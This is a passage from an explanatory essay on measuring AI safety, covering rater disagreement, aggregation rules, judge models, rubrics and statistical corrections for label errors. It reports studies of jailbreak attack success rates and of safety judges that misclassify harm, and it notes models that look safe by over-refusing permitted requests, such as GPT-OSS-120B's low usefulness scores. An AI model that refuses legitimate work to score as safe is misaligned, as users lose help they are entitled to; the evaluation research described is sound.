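The word "reasonable" is also ambiguous. A tolerant rater may tick both boxes for a reply they consider safe, because they can imagine someone objecting. The 60% then partly measures how many people find the objection defensible, which can be useful to know but is different from the share who think the reply is unsafe.

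### Choosing a judge model for toxic comments

Undecided raters matter even more when a team uses gold labels to choose a judge model. In the example with 24% "unsafe" votes, the gold label is "safe". A judge model whose response sets never include "unsafe" matches this label perfectly. Another judge might have the same mix of response sets as the raters but tend to choose "unsafe" when a set contains both answers. This second judge would fail the check, even though it is closer to the raters' views.

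Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect in Civil Comments, a dataset of public comments that people had rated for toxicity. An earlier version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compares five judge models, all since superseded. The raters had made forced choices, so nobody knew their response sets. The researchers therefore assumed a value for β, the probability that a rater who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic".

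They then checked how often each judge model would make the same allow-or-block decision as the raters at a 50% cutoff. Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed best with the majority label, which doesn't depend on β because it uses only the forced choices. It was also the best judge for the filter when β was 0.2 or below, but when β was 0.3 it made the same decision as the raters on 55% of comments, compared with 84% for Mistral Small.

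The final version extends the comparison to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets. This is the largest loss in the comparison, so a typical loss may be much smaller.

The toxicity result depends heavily on β, which nobody measured. Guerdan and colleagues argue that 0.3 is plausible because Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Mistral Small, the two models closest to the human ratings, had values of 0.32 and 0.44 when prompted for both kinds of answer. The other three models had values between 0.04 and 0.11. How language models answer is also weak evidence of how people would have answered.

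Mistral Small's results also look odd. Its agreement with the raters' decisions rises steadily from 6% when β is 0 to 100% when β is 0.4. We would expect this pattern from a judge that flags nearly every comment, since a high enough β makes nearly every comment count as toxic. The experiment shows convincingly that an unmeasured habit of raters can reverse the ranking of judges, but it doesn't show that Mistral Small was a good judge of toxicity.

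The estimated amount of toxicity was just as sensitive. At the 50% cutoff, raising β from 0 to 0.05 doubled it. A jump this large suggests that many comments scored just below the cutoff. For the later experiments, the researchers chose Civil Comments items with middling agreement, between 0.2 and 0.5, so a more ordinary sample would probably be less sensitive.

### Comparing groups of raters

Response sets can show that raters hold different views, but not who holds which view. One way to find out is a multilevel model, which estimates several influences on a vote at once. A simple version is:

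log-odds of "unsafe" = overall level + item effect + rater effect + group effect

Log-odds rescale probabilities so that the effects can be added together. The item effect captures how objectionable the item is, the rater effect captures how strict the rater is, and the group effect captures what members of a group, such as an age group, have in common. The rater effect matters because each DICES-350 rater judged 350 conversations. Without it, one very strict person's ratings would count as 350 separate pieces of evidence about their group. Another term can let the group effect vary by topic, since a group may be stricter about racism but no different on medical advice.

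Christopher Homan and others fitted Bayesian models of this kind to DICES, using raters' demographic attributes to predict their ratings. A Bayesian model starts with a rough estimate of how large the effects are and updates it with the data.

Another method compares agreement inside a group with agreement across its boundary. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, used it on a dataset of AI-generated images called DIVE. They recruited 637 raters from 30 combinations of gender, age band and ethnicity. Each person scored about 50 of 1,000 images on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found the image themselves and once for how harmful others would find it. (The comments about red paint and distorted faces came from the same raters.)

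The Group Association Index divides the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with everyone else. A value of 1 means belonging to the group makes no difference. The index was 1.04 for women and 0.98 for men, but 1.12 for Black raters, 1.30 for Black millennials and 1.39 for Black members of Generation Z (aged 18 to 27). The last three values remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. In some groups, members agreed less with each other than with everyone else. Among raters aged 44 and over, the Latinx and East Asian groups both scored 0.83.

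Even groups with high index values have plenty of internal disagreement. Overall agreement between raters was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. If a group agreed with outsiders at about that level, an index of 1.39 would mean its internal agreement was about 0.33.

The differences in average strictness were smaller still. When raters were asked about harm to themselves, a woman gave a higher score than a man with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, the largest ethnic gap, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The age difference was still statistically significant because there were almost 32,000 responses.

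When raters judged harm to others, the gaps narrowed to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for ethnicity. So a safety test in which raters judge only whether "people" would find something harmful may understate the difference between groups.

DIVE probably also has more disagreement than an ordinary set of images, because Rastogi and colleagues prioritized images on which earlier raters, trained in the safety policy, had been most evenly split. This was sensible for studying disagreement, but the figures do not measure how often people disagree about the images a model produces in everyday use.

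### Three rules for one split vote

Once a team knows how each group of raters voted, it must decide how to use that information. For example, 20 of 100 raters might call an item unsafe, with the 100 drawn from five groups of 20. If 11 of the 20 objections come from one group, then 55% of that group objects, compared with about 11% of the other raters (9 of 80).

| Rule | Result for this item | Unsafe rate for 1,000 such items |
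|---|---|---|
| Majority of all raters | Safe | 0% |
| Average of all votes | 0.2 of an unsafe item | 20% |
| Majority of the most affected group | Unsafe | 100% |

The majority rule is predictable, and a few unusual raters can't easily swing it. But a group that makes up a fifth of the panel can never win a vote by itself, even if all its members object. If the reply contains a slur that only that group recognises, the other 80 raters outvote the people who understood it.

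The average keeps the minority's votes and treats every rater equally. As a score for a whole model, though, it is ambiguous. An unsafe rate of 20% could mean that everyone objects to one reply in five, or that one person in five objects to every reply. A content filter also can't act on an average, because it has to block or allow the whole reply.

Using the majority label from the most affected group gives extra weight to people who may have first-hand knowledge of the harm. The DICES conversation about "the lynching tree" is a good case for this approach, because Black raters called it unsafe far more often than White raters did. Deciding who is affected is difficult, though. The group that objects most isn't necessarily the group that the reply could hurt, since people sometimes object to content because they dislike seeing others' behaviour. For the DIVE prompt "muslim drinking", Muslims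 who find the image insulting, Muslims who drink and people who disapprove of alcohol could all claim to be affected.

### Small groups and weak proxies

With only twenty people sampled, the 95% confidence interval for the group's 55% runs from about 34% to 74%, so a second sample from the same group could easily produce a majority for "safe".

The problem gets worse if the team looks through all the groups and picks the one that objected most. If 40% of people in every group would call an item unsafe, the chance that at least 11 of 20 raters in a particular group object is about 13%, but the chance that this happens in at least one of five groups is about 49%. The rule would flag about half of such items by chance, even though the groups do not differ. Naming the affected group before anyone looks at the votes lowers the chance to 13% again, but then somebody has to match each item to a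 group.

Multilevel models reduce the noise by pulling estimates for small groups towards the overall average. If groups typically differ from the average by about 10 percentage points, a simple version of this calculation would lower the 55% to about 36%. That is a sensible guess when nothing else is known about the item, but a bad one if the group has spotted a coded insult, because the model then treats an unusual but correct reaction as probable noise. More raters from the group would help in both cases.

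DIVE has about 32 responses per image, or roughly six from each ethnicity and one from each of the 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. That is enough to show how young Black women rate images on average, but not how they as a group rate a particular image, because only about one of them has rated it.

Demographics may also be the wrong way to group raters. Rastogi and colleagues call demographics a "crucial proxy" for viewpoints, but a probability of 0.57 means that knowing two raters' ethnicities barely helps predict which of them will be stricter. Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement between their three psychiatrists to clinical frameworks and norms, and explicitly not to demographics. A panel balanced by age, gender and ethnicity could easily miss that kind of disagreement.

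A better approach might be to ask raters about what plausibly shapes their judgements, such as their values or their experience with the harm in question. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgements about harm, records a wider range of rater traits than DIVE and analyses how features of both raters and prompts contribute to the ratings. Teams can also group raters by how they vote, but this only shows which raters agree, without explaining why. One practical advantage of demographic categories is that a company can check whether its panel includes older people or Black people much more easily than whether it includes every relevant moral outlook.

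### Deciding what to allow

Critics rightly object that a label distribution doesn't determine what a model should be permitted to do. If 20% of people object to a joke, a company can't decide whether to block it from that figure alone. The company must also consider how bad the harm would be, who would suffer it and what users would lose if the joke disappeared, which no aggregation rule can do for it.

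Turning raters' votes into a gold label requires someone to choose how to combine them. Keeping the distribution of votes lets other people see what happens under a different choice. Suppose two models each give 1,000 answers. Model A gives 50 that every rater calls unsafe, Model B gives 250 that a fifth of raters call unsafe, and nobody objects to the rest. Averaged across raters, the unsafe rate is 5% for both models. Under a majority vote, it is 5% for A and 0% for B. If a tenth of the raters is enough to flag an answer, it is still 5% for A but 25% for B.

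Few people would hesitate to call B safer if A's 50 answers are instructions for making a poison and B's 250 are tasteless jokes. The choice is much harder if B's 250 answers are insults that only one minority recognises, and a company that publishes just one of the three rates makes that choice for everyone.

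## Replacing the gold label with a judge model and written criteria

Keeping every vote still requires human voters, so most benchmark makers have a judge model grade the outputs instead, mainly because it is cheap. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, sent nearly 130,000 grading requests to five judge models in a day for US$237, or about a fifth of a cent per judgement.

### From an output to a verdict

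A judge model gets its own prompt. For the item about the neighbour's dog, that prompt might contain the user's question, the chatbot's reply, an instruction to decide whether the reply is safe, and a required answer format. Software then extracts the verdict from the judge's answer. Some teams use a general-purpose model such as GPT-4o as the judge, while others use a safety classifier, usually a smaller model trained to flag harmful text.

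*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these choices vary by running eight automatic evaluators from published research on the same replies. Four of them were GPT-4o with different prompts. One prompt gave it only the reply and asked for a harm rating from 1 to 5. Another listed 14 kinds of harm and asked for scores from 0 to 10. A third included the original request, ruled out vague or benign answers, and asked for a yes or no.

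A judge's verdicts depend partly on what it is shown. OpenAI's moderation tool, one of the eight, scores the reply without the request. It wrongly flagged 34 replies from one model. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons, and the topic apparently triggered the flags.

A judge that gives scores also needs a cutoff. Wan and colleagues counted replies rated 3 or more on the 1–5 scale as harmful, which gave a rate of 4.6%. Some researchers count only the top rating, which would have lowered the rate to 1.3%. The 0–10 judge's rate hardly changed with the cutoff (5.6% to 6.2%) because most of its scores were at one end of the scale or the other. A team can easily check how much the cutoff matters by recalculating its unsafe rate at several cutoffs.

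Researchers often leave the underlying standard unstated. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took their definition from an earlier paper or left it to the evaluator.

### Rubrics written for a single prompt

A rubric sets out in writing what a grader must check in an answer. It can apply to a whole benchmark or to a single prompt. For the dog item, a rubric might have three checks:

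1. The reply gives a dose or explains how to hide a drug in food.
2. The reply names a drug that the user could buy and give to the dog without a vet. (Exempt: naming it only to warn against it.)
3. The reply encourages the user to act without telling the owner.

The reply in the example fails only the second check, because it names an antihistamine. Anyone who disagrees can now see what to dispute. But whoever wrote that check also decided the question that split the five raters, so the rubric's author now makes the value judgement instead of the raters.

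Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, tested this approach on a large scale. Their benchmark, DiagSafe, has 3,489 prompts in English and Chinese, each with its own rubric. They built it in stages:

1. They collected public safety rules from the European Union, the United States, China and elsewhere, and extracted 204 provisions.
2. A language model merged the provisions into 84 kinds of harm. For each, it wrote a specification with a definition and lists of dangerous and permitted behaviour, which safety experts then revised.
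3. Another model, Hy3, used the specification to write a rubric for each prompt, with 4.5 safety checks on average. Each check has its own exemptions, such as refusals or general factual discussion.
4. A judge model goes through the checks. A reply counts as unsafe if it triggers at least one and no exemption applies.

Eight further checks measure how useful the reply was, on a separate scale from 0 to 3. This exposes models that look safe because they refuse so much. GPT-OSS-120B had low unsafe rates, but its usefulness score was below 1.5 in most categories.

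The team compared the judge models' verdicts with human labels on 236 replies. Hy3 matched the human label 95.3% of the time with the rubrics and 87.3% with a generic safety instruction. The rubrics raised two other judge models' scores by about 5 and 9 percentage points, to near 90%. Four trained classifiers scored between 69% and 87%. The three judge models also agreed more with each other when using the rubrics, with kappas rising from 0.56–0.77 to 0.83–0.86.

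Giving the judges the full specification for the relevant kind of harm barely helped, and two of the three did slightly worse with it than with the generic instruction. So the benefit seems to come from working out in advance what a bad answer to this particular prompt would contain, which a judge given a long general policy has to do itself.

The sample is small, so Hy3's gain of 8 points amounts to 19 replies. Hy3 also wrote the rubrics, which may be why it did better with them than the other two judges. Experts found 251 of the 252 rubrics they reviewed reasonable, but a reasonable rubric can still omit a harm. Li, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their generated specifications may miss rare, new or very local dangers.

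The rubrics give developers more information than a label does. One DiagSafe prompt asks for warm, humorous answers about inhaling the gas from cream canisters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro described the pleasant sensations without enough warning, while MiniMax-M3 also explained how to produce the gas and where to get it. With a single label, both replies would be marked "unsafe".

Detailed criteria work especially well when the checks are close to factual. In *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents respond to a computer break-in, a security expert and several judge models graded the same work with the same rubric. Their agreement was 0.94 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. However, the comparison used only one expert and 60 checkpoints, and it is easier to agree on whether an agent handled a break-in correctly than on whether a joke is harmful.

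A judge model can misapply even a clear criterion. Han and Kim used a medical criterion that a reply meets only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded a reply made up entirely of such questions, it correctly explained that the reply failed, but then marked the criterion as met.

### Agreement on easy cases

Wan and colleagues' comparison shows why a high agreement figure can be misleading. They used an automated attack to try to get harmful answers out of two older Llama models. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 replies and judged only 48 harmful by their own criterion. The eight evaluators agreed on 928 replies (89%), calling 918 harmless and 10 harmful. They split on the other 112, which included 39 (81%) of the 48 replies the researcher had judged harmful.

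The table shows five of the eight evaluators. The last row is an imaginary evaluator that calls every reply harmless.

| Evaluator | Harmful replies missed (of 48) | False alarms | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 9 | 8 | 98.4% | 0.81 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 3 | 20 | 97.8% | 0.79 |
| List of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 96.7% | 0.69 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 97.4% | 0.65 |
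| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 92.3% | 0.21 |
| Always "harmless" | 48 | 0 | 95.4% | 0 |

The imaginary evaluator has higher raw agreement than OpenAI Moderation, although it flags no harmful replies. Since more than 95% of the replies are harmless, raw agreement mostly measures how well an evaluator recognises refusals. Kappa corrects for this but doesn't separate misses from false alarms. The phrase list and the HarmBench classifier have similar kappas, yet the classifier misses three times as many harmful replies. A team that worries mainly about missed harm should report the misses separately.

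The errors can also change which model looks safer. By the human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, a difference that chance could easily explain. The HarmBench classifier put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 3 look safer, while OpenAI Moderation put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes Llama 2 look safer. The other six evaluators put the two models within one percentage point of each other. All eight gave a second, much stronger attack a higher success rate than the first, so even crude judges can detect large differences.

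Some of the "errors" reflect different standards. Asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the GPT-4o judge with yes-or-no criteria treated it as parody. The human criterion required fake news to be plausible enough to cause harm, but for weapons or hacking it counted any real attempt to help, even if the instructions wouldn't work. Another annotator might use different criteria, so the kappas measure agreement with one person's written standard.

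### Near chance on flagged replies

The most pessimistic evidence comes from an audit in March 2026. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, ran five ways of eliciting harmful answers, from plain requests to optimised attacks, on four open models. A first judge screened the replies, and people then labelled 6,642 that it had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed that 1,437 of them, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper is careless with its figures. It also gives the total as 6,442, although the parts add up to 6,642, and it prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round.)

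The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset in which half the replies were harmful, so guessing would score 50%. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 53% in one passage and 57% in another. The HarmBench classifier got 45% on Llama 3.1's answers to plain requests and 58% on those of a larger Gemma model. Changing the cutoff didn't make the judges reliable. JailJudge, another of the four, scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

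These errors distort reported success rates most when an attack makes many attempts. A judge that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless replies will raise about ten false alarms in 10,000 such replies, and one is enough for the attack to count as a success. Schwinn and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also called harmful. A reported rate of 80% with a precision of 25% would become 20%. In one comparison, an attack that samples many variations of a request went from the highest success rate to the lowest with the correction.

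This correction can only lower a rate, because nobody labelled the replies that the first judge had passed as safe. The same selection makes the four judges look less accurate than they would in ordinary use, because they graded only replies that the first judge had flagged as unsafe, and most of the replies left out were probably easy to grade. The audit shows that these judges are poor at separating real harm from things that resemble it, but not that they would do no better than chance on all of a model's output. All four are older, specialised systems, and the researchers tested no leading general-purpose model.

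*Chain of Risk* (2026) reports better results from comparing judge models with three human annotators on 80 samples, balanced across kinds of failure. When scoring the severity of the tested models' written reasoning, judges and people agreed exactly 85% of the time, compared with 81% for pairs of people. On the simpler question of safe or unsafe, the kappas between judges and people were 0.71 and 0.74.

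A judge's accuracy on one set of outputs is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, which may explain why such findings conflict. Llama Guard 3 had a kappa of 0.79 in Wan and colleagues' comparison. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 11,100 human-labelled replies from 11 model configurations under 12 kinds of request, and its kappa was −0.006, slightly worse than chance. The two teams used different labelling standards and set up the classifier differently, so the outputs may not explain the whole gap. Teams still need to check a judge on outputs from the model and the kind of test it will grade.

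### When the policy changes

Safety rules differ between products. A newsroom tool has to discuss violence that a children's app should avoid. In principle, a company can put its own policy in the judge's prompt. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that works with 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers started with a conventional policy and a set of user requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Human annotators had recorded the topic and severity of each request, so the researchers could work out the correct label under any policy. One altered policy made all mentions of self-harm safe and all mentions of sex unsafe. Another made every mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even a request for help resources. On average, the judge models changed about 5% of their verdicts under the altered policies,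 when they should have changed more than 15%.

When the researchers removed the conventional policy from the prompt, the judges were about as accurate as they were with it. This suggests that the judges were mostly applying standards learned in training. An ordinary benchmark can't reveal this problem, because its policy usually resembles those standards.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers declared ball sports unsafe and everything else safe. Most judges followed this rule almost perfectly on texts about sport and other harmless topics, so they could apply an unfamiliar definition. In the second, the researchers removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to sort requests into "category 1" and "category 2" under the same rules. The judges then changed their verdicts in response to the altered policies more than twice as often as before.

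More changes did not always make the verdicts more accurate. With the neutral categories, accuracy under the first altered policy rose from 57.5% to 68.1%. Under the second, stricter policy, accuracy hardly improved, and it fell from 68.4% to 49.4% when the judges graded chatbot replies as well as requests. Neutral wording is worth trying, but a team would have to check the results against human labels made under its own policy.

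Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found judges more responsive. They gave five judge models a strict and then a lenient version of the same policy for AI agents. Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. This may be an easier test, since it relaxes a familiar rule instead of reversing it. The researchers also deliberately included many cases on which strict and lenient human labels differ.

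Weng and colleagues also reworded the policy, and three people confirmed that each version kept the original meaning. Moving the exceptions to the front changed up to 9.1% of one judge's verdicts, beyond the changes from rerunning the same prompt. GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable judge in the study, showed no such effect. Stronger models may therefore be less sensitive to wording, but this result comes from only one model.

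### Who checks the judge

Nearly all the evidence on judge models so far comes from comparing them with people. This makes the case for replacing gold labels circular, because a team trusts the judge for reproducing gold labels, and the judge then reproduces any errors in them too. On DICES-350, a judge that copied the experts perfectly would report an unsafe rate of 50%, and one that copied the crowd majority would report 24%, yet each would pass validation against the labels it copied.

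Judge models can also influence the human labels they are tested against. Lin and colleagues had a person score each of their 11,100 replies, then compared that score with those of two judge models, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model. If the three scores differed by more than two points on a ten-point scale, two more people reviewed the reply without seeing the models' scores. This is a sensible way to save labour, but people mostly rechecked labels that conflicted with the models, so mistakes that the models shared with the first annotator were likely to survive. GPT-4o later came first among the judges tested, with a kappa of 0.76. The procedure may have helped it, though nobody has measured by how much.

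Han and Kim tried to improve rubrics without human labels. They found the clauses on which five judge models disagreed most and had another model rewrite them. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.58 to 0.65, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and casual dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The rewriting model could make an ambiguous clause precise, but it had no information about which meaning the experts intended. None of the material was specifically about safety, but the same problem would arise with a vague safety rule.

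Using a panel of judges doesn't solve the problem either. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their four judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. Unanimity helps identify cases that the judges treat alike, but someone still has to check whether they are right.

Judge models still have advantages over a fixed set of labels. They can grade answers that didn't exist when people did the labelling, and they can grade more answers than any human panel could. Cheaper designs are also improving. Lin and colleagues had small models argue for and against each reply before a final verdict, and reached a kappa of 0.73 at less than half the cost of GPT-4o.

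Judge models are also fairly consistent. A judge model applies the same instructions to every reply, whereas the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study each applied a different standard. But when Weng and colleagues ran identical prompts several times, between 0.7% and 6.8% of pairs of verdicts differed, depending on the model. A consistent judge also repeats its mistakes, so grading more replies won't average them out.

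The third advantage is that judges are easy to update. A company that changes a rule can regrade all its stored outputs overnight without recruiting anyone. Judges can also use new facts. When Alloula and colleagues explained slang and events from after mid-2024 in the prompt, the judges' average F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, rose by 0.06, or about 10%. Judges seem to take in new facts more easily than new values, so humans should recheck them after a policy change, even when a vocabulary change doesn't require it.

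A team can get more from human labelling by choosing carefully which replies to label. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, a person who labelled only the 112 disputed replies would have seen 39 of the 48 harmful ones with about a tenth of the work. Llama Guard 3 missed only three harmful replies, so at most three can have been missed by all eight evaluators. Other groups of judges may miss more of the same replies, so the team should also label a random sample of those that every judge passed. It would also need that sample to correct its unsafe rate statistically for the judge's errors.

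## Correcting scores when every label may be wrong

The human labels that teams use to check a judge model contain mistakes too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing, gives examples that Chouldechova and others found in sets of supposedly harmful prompts. They include requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for talking points in favour of a political policy. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts marked "harmful", 30 of them by mistake. A model that answers those 30 and refuses the rest gets an unsafe rate of 3%, while a model that refuses everything gets a better score of 0% because its needless refusals are counted as safe.

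Wrong labels can also change which option looks best. *Beware of Unreliable Data in Model Evaluation* (Mauck and Mueller, 2023) compared prompts that asked Google's FLAN-T5 model to classify text as polite or impolite. The prompts with the best test scores were often worse than others because some of the test labels were unreliable. Mauck and Mueller's employer, Cleanlab, worked on data quality at the time, so it had an interest in this result.

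People can recheck a few hundred labels by hand, but not tens of thousands. Statistical methods can correct the overall unsafe rate even if nobody knows which labels are wrong.

### Known error rates

The oldest method requires the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of unsafe outputs it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of safe outputs it passes. If 200 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 flags 180 of the unsafe outputs and 120 of the 800 safe ones. The observed unsafe rate is then 30%, although the true rate is 20%.

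In general,

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen solved this for the true rate in 1978, when they were working on medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, that is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%.

The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Because the formula divides by J, any error in the numerator grows as the judge gets worse. At a J of 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the numerator becomes an error of ten points in the corrected score.

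*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for judge models and shows how to calculate the uncertainty of the corrected score. A team has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of outputs labelled by both humans and the judge. Suppose this set has 100 unsafe and 100 safe outputs, and the judge then grades 10,000 new ones. The 95% confidence interval around the corrected rate of 20% runs from roughly 12% to 28%. Having the judge grade more outputs would barely narrow the interval, because more than 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity.

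If people had labelled 200 of the new outputs at random, the interval would have run from about 14% to 26%, so using the judge makes this estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues calculate that when a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, the correction beats using the same human labels to estimate the rate directly only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. For the correction to help at a true rate of 1%, both have to be about 99%. Safety tests often deal with rates this low, so the correction will often be a poor use of human labels.

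Lee and colleagues also checked seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Error rates that don't carry over

Calibration labels are much more useful if a team can reuse them for every new model. The formula allows this even when the new model is much safer or less safe than the old one, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

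A judge's error rates may well change when it scores a new model's replies. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that attacks which add strings of odd characters to a prompt may produce confused replies that judges wrongly flag, while attacks based on persuasion produce coherent harmful text that judges recognise. Suppose 20% of a new model's replies are harmful, and the judge's sensitivity is still 0.90 but its specificity has fallen from 0.85 to 0.80. The judge flags 34% of the replies, and correcting that figure with the old specificity gives an estimate of 25% instead of 20%.

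Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case with biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared calibration widened the gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model before sharing a calibration between them. This check is useful but not sufficient, because on mathematics questions the shared correction gave one model a confident lead even though the two were practically tied and their J values were not clearly different.

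The problem may be larger for AI agents, which work through many steps before a judge grades them. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges that graded agents on web tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of attempts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. An agent that takes more steps would therefore look less successful than it is, although length may not be the cause, since long attempts may also differ in other ways. One remedy is to estimate error rates separately for different kinds of output, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows, but each kind then needs its own human labels.

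### Accuracy from agreement alone

A team with several raters and no trusted labels can still learn something about the raters' accuracy, because accurate raters tend to agree with each other. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method for estimating that accuracy in 1979.

The simplest case has three raters and two labels. Assume that safe and unsafe items are equally common, that each rater is equally accurate on both, and that the raters' errors are independent given an item's true label. Independence means that one rater's mistake on an item doesn't change the probability that another rater is also wrong, once the true label is known.

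Define two raters' agreement score as the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If they agree on 74% and disagree on 26%, the score is 0.48. (Under these assumptions, it equals Cohen's kappa.) Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, the score is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) − a₁(1 − a₂) − (1 − a₁)a₂ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

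Write e for 2a − 1, which is a rater's share of right answers minus their share of wrong ones. Each agreement score is then the product of two e's. If the three pairs score 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, we have

e₁e₂ = 0.48, e₁e₃ = 0.40, e₂e₃ = 0.30

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives e₁² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so e₁ = 0.8. Then e₂ = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and e₃ = 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5. Since a = (1 + e) / 2, the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 75%.

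The equations have a second solution, in which every e is negative and the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 25%. To rule it out, we have to assume that the raters are better than chance. Two raters would not be enough, because a single score of 0.48 fits many pairs of accuracies.

Dawid and Skene's full method drops the assumptions about equal classes and equal accuracy on both. Each rater gets a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each label to items of each true class. The calculation usually starts from the majority labels and then alternates between two steps:

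1. Estimate every rater's confusion matrix, using the current labels as the truth.
2. Recalculate how probable each label is for each item, giving more weight to raters whose matrices look more accurate.

The procedure stops when the estimates barely change. In the example, when the two weaker raters both disagree with the best one, the odds are 12 to 9 that the two are right, or about 57%.

Later researchers found more direct calculations. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) ranks raters using only how the answers of each pair of raters vary together. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) also uses patterns among sets of three raters. Those patterns matter when one class is much rarer than the other, and unsafe outputs are usually much rarer than safe ones.

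### Judges that make the same mistakes

This method assumes that the raters make errors independently. Suppose the same three raters have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 75%, but the two weaker ones are judge models built on the same underlying model. They share many mistakes and therefore agree on 80% of items instead of 65%, which raises their agreement score from 0.30 to 0.60. The calculation then gives e₁² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.32, and the estimated accuracies are 78%, 92% and 85%. The best rater is ranked last because the other two raters' agreement on shared mistakes is counted as evidence of their accuracy.

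Different judge models often share mistakes even when they come from different companies. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) lists overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts as causes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect with nine models from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the gold label was the majority vote of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

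9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they were right only 91% of the time. The best single model was 71.8% accurate. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with the roughly 94% it would have reached with independent errors. Dawid and Skene's method and weighted voting closed at most 11% of that gap.

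The human majority isn't a perfect standard here. Kohli deliberately sampled a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible answers. The method would still be flawed, though, because a defensible view shared by the models would distort its results in the same way as a shared mistake.

Some newer methods try to model the dependence between judges. *CARE* (2026) allows for hidden factors other than quality that influence several judges' scores at once. But how much of three judges' agreement comes from shared mistakes cannot be determined from their votes alone. Ameur and colleagues conclude that this requires outside information, such as human labels. In one of their simulations, the true rate was 52.5%. Assuming independence gave an estimate of 50.2%, while allowing for the actual amount of dependence gave a range from 41%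 to 60%.

### A small human sample beside a large judged one

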